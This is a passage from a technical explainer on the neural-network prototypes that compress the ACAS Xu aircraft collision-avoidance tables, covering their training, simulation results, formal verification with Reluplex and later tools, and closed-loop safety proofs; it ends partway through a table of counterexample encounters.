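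Julian and colleagues tried simpler models before neural networks. A linear model was useless because its typical error was about as large as the spread of the values. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes changed the preferred advisory in more than 6 percent of states. A single network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters changed it in 2 percent and needed 2.4 megabytes. Training took four days on four graphics processors.

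The usual training method minimizes squared error, which can give accurate costs but the wrong advisory. Suppose the table gives a cost of 10.0 for "clear of conflict" and 10.4 for a strong left turn, so the system should not advise a turn. One network predicts 10.3 and 10.2, and another predicts 9.6 and 10.9. The first has the smaller squared error, 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 compared with 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, but it advises a turn.

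The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error by a penalty factor when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of another, since only these errors can change the choice. The factor for the best advisory is four times the factor for the others, because every state has one best advisory and four others. With factors of 40 and 10, the loss for the first network in the example rises to 40 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.04 = 4.0. Neither of the second network's errors is penalised, so its loss stays at 0.41 and training would favour it.

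With ordinary squared error, the network reproduced 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn advisories. The asymmetric loss raised this to between 90 and 94 percent. The overall disagreement is only 2 percent because the table advises no turn in most states.

The network has to reproduce the cost of each advisory because the software uses these costs to average over uncertain positions and to account for several intruders together. Training a network to output only the best advisory would have been simpler.

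### Forty-five smaller networks

The single network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup. ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 intruders, each with several possible positions, so it may need to evaluate the network hundreds of times within a second on a slow computer. Deleting the least important connections did not help enough, since removing 60 percent of them doubled the errors.

The team instead trained 45 small networks, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists these values as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. The software runs only the network that matches the current situation, which takes the other five variables as inputs. This made the calculation 3 percent faster than the table lookup.

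The networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed in *Reluplex* have six hidden layers of 50 units each and five outputs. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, for a total of 598,725 across all the networks, or about 2.4 megabytes. Julian and colleagues describe layers of 45 units, with about 11,000 weights and constants per network. The published simulation results may therefore not come from exactly the networks that other researchers later verified.

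The first set of 45 networks performed worse than the table in simulation, and the team found two causes. One was a penalty that discourages the system from ending a turn advisory while the aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty makes the stored values jump at the edge of the region where it applies. A network computes a continuous function, which fits a jump badly, and training it to fit this one made its values less accurate elsewhere. The team removed the penalty from the training data and had the software calculate it from the positions and speeds and add it to the network's outputs, so the raw outputs of these networks are not the final costs.

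The other cause was the asymmetric loss. In the earlier example, suppose the software adds a run-time cost of 1 to "clear of conflict" to stop a strong turn from ending too soon. The table's costs become 11.0 and 10.4, so the system keeps turning. The second network's costs become 10.6 and 10.9, so it ends the turn. The loss had widened the gap between the two options, and the run-time cost was no longer large enough to close it. The team retrained the networks using the advisory that was best after the run-time costs were added, which brought their behaviour closer to the table's.

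### Table and networks in simulation

Julian and colleagues ran the original table, the folded tables and the single large network through about 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise.

| Version | Size (megabytes) | States where the best advisory changes | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2,400 | – | 15.5 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
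| Folded, tolerance 0.0003 | 813 | 0.34% | 15.5 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Folded, tolerance 0.002 | 493 | 0.36% | 15.5 | 55.6% | 0.77% |
| Folded, tolerance 0.003 | 447 | 5.98% | 13.0 | 65.3% | 0.68% |
| Folded, tolerance 0.03 | 173 | 11.61% | 15.5 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Single network | 2.4 | 2.07% | 12.7 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The network had 18 percent fewer NMACs than the table it was imitating, with fewer alerts and reversals. But a copy can have a low NMAC rate without being accurate. The folded table with a tolerance of 0.003 changed the best advisory in 6 percent of states and also had fewer NMACs, because its errors happened to produce more alerts.

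The researchers attribute the network's advantage to smoothing. The software for the turn table uses the values at the nearest grid point, so the advisory changes in steps as the intruder moves. The network's advisory regions have smooth edges, and some extend further out than the table's. In one encounter, the network alerted seven seconds before the table did and avoided an NMAC. This explanation is plausible, but the network was compared with a thinned table that used a crude lookup. The comparison does not show that the network would outperform the full table, or the same table with the kind of averaging that ACAS Xa uses. The 2016 paper also notes that most of its encounters were near misses, so the reduction in alerts might not hold in ordinary traffic.

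The team then changed the table to reduce split advisories and tested the 45 networks against the new version in 10 million encounters.

| Version | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal | Encounters with a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 14.7 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First 45 networks | 18.5 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Penalty removed from training data | 15.6 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
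| Also trained with run-time costs | 14.5 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first 45 networks had 25 percent more NMACs than the table. The final version had 1.4 percent fewer than the table, with fewer alerts and split advisories but 16 percent more reversals. If every encounter counted equally, the final networks would have had about 1,451 NMACs and the table 1,472. The difference of 21 is well below the standard error of about 54 for two separate samples. A matched-pair comparison would reduce that error, but the amount can't be calculated from the overall rates. The results support the claim that the final networks were about as safe as the table in these encounters, but not that they were safer.

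### Between and beyond the grid points

An engineer can check every entry in a table. The software for the turn table uses the nearest grid point, so checking all 120 million entries also covers every position in between, at least when the state is known exactly. A network instead calculates an answer for each input. The number of possible inputs is practically unlimited, and a network that is accurate at the grid points may be inaccurate between them.

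Take a network with one input, x, and three ReLU units:

f(x) = 4 · [max(0, x − 0.25) − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.75)]

If the table contains 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2, this network matches it exactly at all three points, but f(0.5) is 1. The 2 percent disagreement figure has the same limitation, because the researchers measured it at the table's grid points, which were also the training data.

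A correct answer is also harder to define. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, point out that a set of examples specifies a network's behaviour only at those points. The nearest table entry could serve as the standard everywhere else, but then the smoothing that seemed to help in simulation would count as error. Outside the training range, there are no longer nearby entries on each side for comparison. The training data stop at speeds of 1,200 feet per second, but a network will still return five costs for an aircraft flying at 2,000.

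A network is also harder to repair locally than a table. An engineer can change one table entry without affecting the rest, but changing a weight in an early layer can affect the output for every input. When Julian and colleagues deleted connections, the errors were scattered across the whole policy. Retraining a network to fix one bad advisory can therefore create another elsewhere.

Katz and colleagues argued that 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out faults in a continuous network, and developed a way to prove that a property holds over a whole region of inputs.

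### Whether approved systems use the networks

The published standard for ACAS Xu is based on lookup tables. The algorithms volume of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) covers one module for vertical advisories and another for turns. Its statement of scope refers readers elsewhere for how the designers optimized the tables and does not mention neural networks.

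Katz and colleagues called the 45 networks an early prototype and a potential replacement for the table. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, also called them prototypes. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, they also built two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, each with its own networks. Those networks are even further removed from the approved equipment. In 2023, Pagetti still presented replacing the tables with networks as a research topic, with a backup for cases where the networks copy the tables badly.

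This evidence is indirect, but it all indicates that the approved versions of ACAS X use tables and that the networks have remained in research. The rules may not exclude networks permanently. According to a summary in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the standard for ACAS Xa and Xo lets a manufacturer depart from requirements tied to one particular implementation if it shows equivalent performance and the equipment still works with other systems. A manufacturer that wanted to use networks would have to supply that evidence, and in 2018 Julian and colleagues knew of no precedent for neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics.

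## Proving properties of the networks with Reluplex and later tools

A neural network is a formula with fixed weights, so a program can analyze all the inputs in a region at once. Katz and colleagues did this for the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks in 2017. Their program, Reluplex, takes a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and checks the property that no input in the region produces a forbidden output. If it finds a counterexample, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it proves there is none, the property holds throughout the region, including between the grid points of the training data.

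These are open-loop properties, meaning that each concerns the output of a single run of a network. One of them is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The region consists of all inputs with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980, v₂ ≥ 960

Here ρ is the distance between the aircraft in feet. θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ is its heading, both in radians relative to the ownship's heading, so an intruder flying exactly the opposite way has a ψ of π. The speeds of the ownship and the intruder, v₁ and v₂, are in feet per second. The advisory with the lowest score, or cost, wins, so the forbidden outputs are those with

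score(clear of conflict) ≤ score(a), for each of the four turn advisories a

To prove the property, a program has to show that no input satisfies all of these inequalities together.

### Why the problem is hard

Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the sign of each unit's input were known, each unit would reduce to either its input or zero, and the whole network would become a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, could then quickly check whether a property holds. When the signs are unknown, each unit doubles the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

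Most of these cases never occur. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary that cuts the input space in two, and many on–off combinations match no point in that space. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units and found that the boundaries formed only 91 regions, out of about a million possible combinations. With five inputs and 50 units in the first layer, as in ACAS Xu, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, but the boundaries can form at most about 2.4 million regions. Each later layer divides these regions further, so the total can still become very large.

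Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can therefore check a proposed answer quickly, and a fast method for finding answers would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof translates one such problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, one has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, each of the form "a or b or c".

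Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit can evaluate a condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The value of y is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. The network represents "not a" as 1 − a. The final output is the sum of the y values, so with n conditions it can equal n only if all the conditions can hold at once. Extra units handle inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem. This result is about the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

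### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. Simplex gives every variable a starting value. If a variable is outside its allowed bounds, simplex moves it back inside and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It repeats this until every variable is within bounds or it reaches one that no adjustment can bring within bounds.

Reluplex gives each hidden unit two variables, z for its value before the ReLU and h for its value after. The program temporarily allows these pairs to break the rule h = max(0, z). It first brings variables back within their bounds, then repairs the broken pairs by changing z or h. A repair can push another variable out of bounds, so the program may have to repeat these steps many times.

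Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units, with z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. The output is y = h₁ + h₂, which equals the absolute value of x. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
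| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not h₁ + h₂ |
| Raise h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h₁ is not max(0, z₁) |
| Raise z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₂ is not −x |
| Lower z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

Where the table shows a broken linear equation, the program stores the mismatch as an extra variable that must return to zero. The answer is yes, because an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. The program never had to check separately whether each unit was on or off.

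Repairs don't always work, so after five attempts on the same pair, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The unit is linear in each case. If neither case has a solution, the original problem has none. In the worst case the program splits on every unit, which takes a very long time but always gives an answer. With exact arithmetic the method is therefore sound and complete, though the actual program used rounded numbers for speed.

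Splitting helps with a harder question about the same network, whether y can reach 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. It can't, because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1. But h₁ and h₂ can each be as large as 1, so the bounds on the separate units allow y to be as large as 2. Splitting on the first unit gives two cases, and both rule out 1.5. If z₁ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, so h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1.

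In this example, splitting on one unit also fixed the other, because the program could work out tighter bounds for it. Similarly, in the ACAS Xu networks, after Reluplex had split on about 10 percent of the units, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others. If the bounds contradicted each other, the program traced the contradiction to the split responsible and undid every later split at once.

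Earlier specialized tools could handle networks with about 20 hidden units. To compare Reluplex with general-purpose solvers, Katz and colleagues posed eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks and allowed four hours for each question. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Each question was whether one output could exceed a certain number. The answer was always yes, so the comparison measured how well the programs find examples, not how well they prove that none exist.

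### The ten properties and the 2017 results

Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties, four of which applied to many networks and six to one network each. The hours in the table are totals for all the networks on which the program finished.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
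| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close, ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close, ahead and flying the same way more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
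| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right turn: strong left turn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left turn: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

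Across 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. Property 1 took about 1.5 million splits in total and about 2.7 hours per network, though later tools are faster.

Nearly all the refutations concern property 2, which was tested on the 36 networks used when the previous advisory was a turn and failed on 35 of them. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team later decided that this was acceptable, in effect concluding that the property was wrong. They may well be right, since a turn away from a distant aircraft is harmless, but their decision also means that the properties were partly guesses about how a good policy would behave.

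Reluplex refuted property 8 with an input for which the network's advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this fault, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

Katz and colleagues also measured how much the inputs could change before the advisory did. They picked five arbitrary points in one network's input space and searched for a different advisory among all inputs that differed from the point by at most δ in each coordinate. At three of the points, the advisory stayed the same for every δ they tried, up to 0.1. At the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. Each test took from about a second to four hours. Proving such a limit for all points at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and the team managed it only for small networks.

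### How much of the input space the properties cover

Katz and colleagues describe three aims for the ten properties: to avoid unnecessary turns, to keep the regions for each advisory free of inconsistent alerts, and to avoid strong turns when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for a long time. They do not say who chose the properties, but two of the five researchers, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also helped to design the networks, and the paper thanks Neal Suchy of the FAA for comments. The properties are sensible expectations from people who knew the system well, but the paper does not derive them from a safety requirement, such as the absence of NMACs.

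The published inequalities determine how much of the input space each property covers. Property 7 covers all of it: distances of 0 to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, and speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Property 3 covers 0.49 percent of the distances, 1.9 percent of the directions, 0.66 percent of the headings and 20 percent of each range of speeds. Multiplying these percentages gives about one part in 40 million of the input space.

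| Property | Share of one network's input space |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 40 million |
| 4 | Zero volume, because it fixes the intruder's heading exactly |
| 5 | 1 in 180 million |
| 6 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 7 | All |
| 8 | 1 in 900 |
| 9 | 1 in 32 million |
| 10 | 1 in 29,000 |

Reluplex timed out on property 7 and refuted property 8. The properties it proved cover at most 0.07 percent of any network's input space, and about 0.02 percent for most networks. Nearly all of that 0.02 percent comes from property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" but doesn't guarantee that this score is the lowest. For most of the networks, only properties 3 and 4 restrict which advisory gets the lowest score and is therefore chosen.

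Volume is a crude measure, because in much of the input space the aircraft are far apart and a poor advisory would do little harm. A few small regions could be enough if they contained the decisions that matter most. Property 3 does not seem to cover such a region. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they will pass each other in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, there will be an NMAC whatever the network advises. The advice comes too late to help, but the property is still a reasonable check that the network has learned something sensible.

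*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a way to choose the regions automatically. Experts on the system supplied important values for each input, which gave 2,662,704 combinations. The researchers ran a network on all of them and checked the advisories. A clustering program then grouped nearby inputs that had the same advisory, and Reluplex tested whether the network gave that advisory everywhere in a region around each group.

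They proved 125 regions completely safe in this sense. In another 52, they could rule out only particular wrong advisories. In one region, the network advises "clear of conflict" for every input within a distance of 0.28 from a central point, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in the five scaled inputs. If each scaled input has a range of one unit, a region of this size fills at most 0.05 percent of the input space. The analysis also found inputs for which the network was wrong, including some where it advised a strong right turn instead of "clear of conflict". The developers confirmed these errors.

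This method finds regions that nobody would have thought to specify by hand. However, it only tests whether the network gives consistent advisories around points that someone has already checked, not whether the advisories at those points keep the aircraft apart.

### How later tools differ

The tiny network is also useful for comparing the tools that came after Reluplex. The question is again whether y can reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

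ReluVal, which researchers at Columbia University published in 2018, calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. Here h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 to 1, so y seems to range from 0 to 2. This takes almost no time, but the result is too wide because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large. When an overestimated range includes forbidden outputs, a program cannot tell whether the network can produce them or whether they come only from the overestimate. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "unknown dilemma".

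ReluVal deals with this by splitting the input region into smaller pieces. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. That bound on y also holds for x between 0 and 1, which settles the question. The tool also tracks how each unit depends on the inputs where it can, which makes the ranges narrower. Splitting suits ACAS Xu well because its networks have only five inputs. An image with thousands of pixels could be split in far too many ways.

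Katz and a larger team released Marabou, the direct successor to Reluplex, in 2019. Like Reluplex, it repairs broken ReLU pairs, but it calculates tighter bounds, handles other kinds of units, and can divide the cases among several processors.

Nnenum, from Stony Brook University, tracks the exact set of values that the network can produce at each layer. A linear step stretches, turns or shifts this set. A ReLU step cuts the set in two if a unit's input can be either positive or negative. In the example, the tool would cut the range from −1 to 1 at zero and find that each half produces exactly the outputs from 0 to 1. The number of pieces can grow quickly in a large network, so nnenum also tries faster overestimates and uses the exact calculation where they fail.

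Alpha-beta-CROWN comes from a group led by the University of Illinois. It encloses each ReLU step between two straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above (z + 1)/2, and therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, so this one calculation rules out 1.5 without any splitting. For the lower line, the tool can use αz with any slope α from 0 to 1. Slopes of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second give y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1, while equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. The tool searches for good slopes. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases and includes the new restrictions in the bounds, a method known as branch and bound. It works on many cases at once on a graphics processor.

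Liang and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their program builds up a subset of the possible outputs. If that subset contains a forbidden output, the property is false; otherwise, the program can report only a level of confidence that the property holds.

### Current solving times

Researchers compare these tools each year in a competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu part had 186 problems, each with a 116-second limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all of them. Every problem that took Reluplex hours or days, or that it could not finish, therefore now takes less than two minutes. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a cloud computer with a graphics processor.

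Several other tools came close. CORA solved 184 problems, and NeuralSAT and nnenum solved 183 each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 92. About half of the problems are therefore easy for current tools, but the rest still need a more thorough method.

The three leading tools agreed that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Reluplex had found that it holds in 130 and fails in 36. The competition has 15 more cases than the 2017 study because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. If all the 2017 answers were correct, these 15 cases and the five that timed out in 2017 account for the nine additional proofs and 11 additional failures.

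Some of these failures may not be faults. Katz and colleagues had excluded three networks from their tests of properties 3 and 4. These networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds. With that much time, giving no alert can be right even if another aircraft is directly ahead. The competition tests whether tools give correct answers about a formula, whether or not the formula describes good behaviour.

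The tools can also make mistakes. The rules deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. In the ACAS Xu part, nnenum received one such penalty and another tool, ACT, received three. When tools disagree, the organisers check the proposed counterexample by running the network on it. There is no equally simple test for a claim that a property holds, but agreement between tools gives some reassurance, especially when their methods differ as much as these do. One of the three that solved everything, Vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI coding assistant, which its developers used over two months.

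The ACAS Xu networks are now among the smaller networks in the competition, where the largest has 138 million weights and constants. Ladner and colleagues also list two new sets of 50 problems based on ACAS Xu. Their format can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could check such properties only on small networks.

### Why the ten properties do not show that aircraft avoid each other

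With present tools, the remaining obstacle is deciding what to prove. A set of networks could satisfy all ten properties and still advise "clear of conflict" everywhere except in the small regions where properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 require a turn. Two fast aircraft approaching head-on at the same altitude would then get no advice to turn until they were 1,800 feet apart, less than a second before they collided.

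The simulations showed that the actual networks are much better than this, but the ten proofs add little to that evidence.

Even a property that covered the whole input space would concern only one advisory at one moment, and none of the ten properties describes how the aircraft move. In an encounter, each advisory affects where the aircraft are when the system chooses the next one, possibly from a different network. Advisories that each look reasonable can still fail as a sequence, for example if the system advises turning left, then right, then left again.

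The proofs also concern the raw scores of a single network. Because the software averages these scores over uncertain positions and may add penalties at run time, the aircraft does not always follow the advisory with the lowest raw score.

Păsăreanu and colleagues explain that connecting the two levels would require two proofs. The first shows that the rest of the system is safe if the network behaves in a certain way, and the second shows that the network does behave that way. For ACAS Xu, the rest of the system includes the motion of both aircraft, and the assumption about the network has to cover every situation that an encounter can lead to. Where the second proof has gaps, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a monitor that detects inputs outside the proved regions and switches to a safe alternative. Because the proofs cover so little of the input space, such a monitor would intervene almost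 all the time.

Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the networks prevent collisions. They suggested combining their method with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had worked out for the tables, to check that following the networks' advisories keeps aircraft apart.

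## Proving that aircraft under the networks' control do not collide

To prove that the networks keep aircraft apart, a program has to analyse the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. Once a second, the software runs the network that matches the current situation. The ownship then turns as advised for a second, which changes the inputs for the next run:

aₖ = the advisory with the lowest score in N(sₖ)

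sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, aₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k seconds, N is the network in use, and F stands for the equations of motion. Closed-loop safety means that no sequence of states produced this way contains an NMAC.

The sequence of advisories matters because a single one hardly changes where an aircraft goes. If the ownship is flying at 200 feet per second, a strong turn shifts it sideways by about 5 feet in the first second and about 1,900 feet after 20 seconds.

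### Following every possible encounter forward

Forward reachability tracks all possible encounters at once. A program divides the possible states into small cells. For each cell, a tool such as ReluVal finds every advisory that the network could give for states inside it. The program then works out where those advisories could take the aircraft within a second, and marks every cell that overlaps this region as reachable. It repeats this second by second. If no reachable cell ever contains an NMAC, the real aircraft cannot have one, as long as they move as the model assumes.

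The marked cells also include states that cannot occur. Suppose the cells are 100 feet wide, and the vertical separation starts between 0 and 100 feet and grows by exactly 30 feet per second. After one second the true range is 30 to 130 feet, which overlaps two cells, so the program marks everything from 0 to 200 feet. After ten seconds the true range is 300 to 400 feet, but the program has marked 0 to 1,100 feet and cannot rule out an NMAC. With cells 20 feet wide, it would have marked 200 to 500 feet, which is enough for a proof.

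An over-approximation can therefore prove safety, but its counterexamples are only weak evidence that the system is unsafe. The program may mark an NMAC cell as reachable only because the cells are wide, and it does not produce a specific encounter that an engineer could replay.

### Proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer applied this method to the networks of their two simplified systems. VerticalCAS has nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. They give the same advisory as the VerticalCAS table in 94.9 percent of states. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level. It uses 653,600 cells, which are narrower where the aircraft are close in altitude, and ReluVal took about five and a half hours of processor time to list the possible advisories.

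The calculation started 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, with every altitude and vertical speed in the model. When horizontal separation was lost, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically in every reachable cell. Two aircraft might stay horizontally close after that, so the program continued. After another 29 seconds, the set of reachable cells stopped changing. Every later step would give the same set, so the proof holds however long the aircraft stay close.

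In this first version, the pilot responds to an ordinary climb or descent advisory by accelerating at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared, or 0.38 g. Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed the acceleration to vary. The proof still held for variations of up to 5 feet per second squared either way, a range that just includes the quarter of g in the standard pilot model. But the guaranteed vertical separation when the aircraft lost horizontal separation fell to 101 feet, one foot more than the NMAC limit. With a variation of 6 feet per second squared, an NMAC cell became reachable.

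A pilot delay of three seconds also made NMACs reachable. A pilot still climbing on an old advisory could pass through the intruder's altitude. The network would then reverse its advice, and the pilot would again respond late. Adding a run-time rule against a second reversal restored the proof. The designers of ACAS X had dealt with repeated reversals in the table similarly.

HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was much harder to analyse. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. They also trained the networks on x and y coordinates rather than distance and bearing, which made the overestimates too loose. Even so, the analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, which took 227 hours of processor time. It showed that if the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the modelled rate, the aircraft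 stay at least 1,046 feet apart horizontally once they have lost vertical separation.

The program checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, and Clavière and colleagues object that such a proof is not completely sound. For HorizontalCAS, the margin is large enough to answer this objection. The aircraft close at no more than 385 feet per second and are never more than half a second from a check, so they cannot come within about 850 feet of each other between checks.

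The proof also failed when the turn rates varied slightly, because an NMAC became reachable. The researchers recomputed the table with a lower alert cost and trained new networks. With these, the proof held for a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, but the networks alerted more often. The researchers could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5 percent, because many cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, and the calculation had to include endless reversals. They also could not prove safety for two aircraft flying at the same speed.

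### The original networks at fixed speeds

Clavière and colleagues analysed five of the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, those for aircraft already at the same altitude. Their method bounds the aircraft's motion throughout each second, including the time between advisories. In their scenario, the ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second.

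The intruder first appears on a circle 8,000 feet from the ownship, the assumed range of the sensors. The researchers divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's heading into 316 intervals, giving 198,764 sets of starting states. When the program could not prove a set safe, it split the set into eight and tried again, up to twice.

After about 12 days on a 24-core computer, the program had proved 90.3 percent of the starting states safe. The share was lowest, around 75 percent, when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The other 9.7 percent are unproved and may or may not be safe. Some may be encounters that no turn could resolve, since two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds have less than six seconds from first detection to an NMAC. The networks can take distances of up to 60,760 feet as input, so a longer sensor range would have left more time to turn.

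### Working backwards from an NMAC

Bak and Tran tried to cover the full range of speeds and distances. Their method avoids analysing the inside of the networks by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before a network runs. Every state in a small block then produces the same advisory, so the program needs to run the network only once for that block.

The program starts from the NMACs and works backwards. Suppose the aircraft are 300 feet apart and the last advisory was a strong right turn. The program undoes one second of that turn to find where the aircraft were a second earlier. It then checks whether any of the five networks that might have been in use would have advised a strong right turn there. If so, the program keeps that state and goes back another second. If not, it discards the state, because the system would not have produced that path. If the program runs out of earlier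 states, the case is proved safe. If it reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found a complete path to an NMAC and the search ends.

Every path found this way is exact for the rounded system. The original networks do not round and may behave differently, so the program replays the path with them. If no NMAC occurs, it halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds an NMAC with the original networks.

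The analysis makes assumptions that favour the system. It assumes that the sensors are perfect, that the ownship responds at once and turns at exactly the advised rate, that both aircraft keep a constant speed, and that the intruder flies straight. These assumptions would limit the value of a proof, but they make a counterexample stronger, because the failure cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow pilot.

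The first attempt rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. This divided the NMACs into 4 blocks of position, 11 of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading. Combining these with five possible previous advisories and two vertical cases (aircraft at the same altitude or converging vertically) gives 1,267,200 partitions to check. For the original networks, the search usually found an NMAC in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

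### Four failures

Bak and Tran describe four of the counterexamples in detail.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Duration (seconds) | Vertical situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn that fails | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | Same altitude |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | Same altitude |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | Converging |
| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 | Same altitude |

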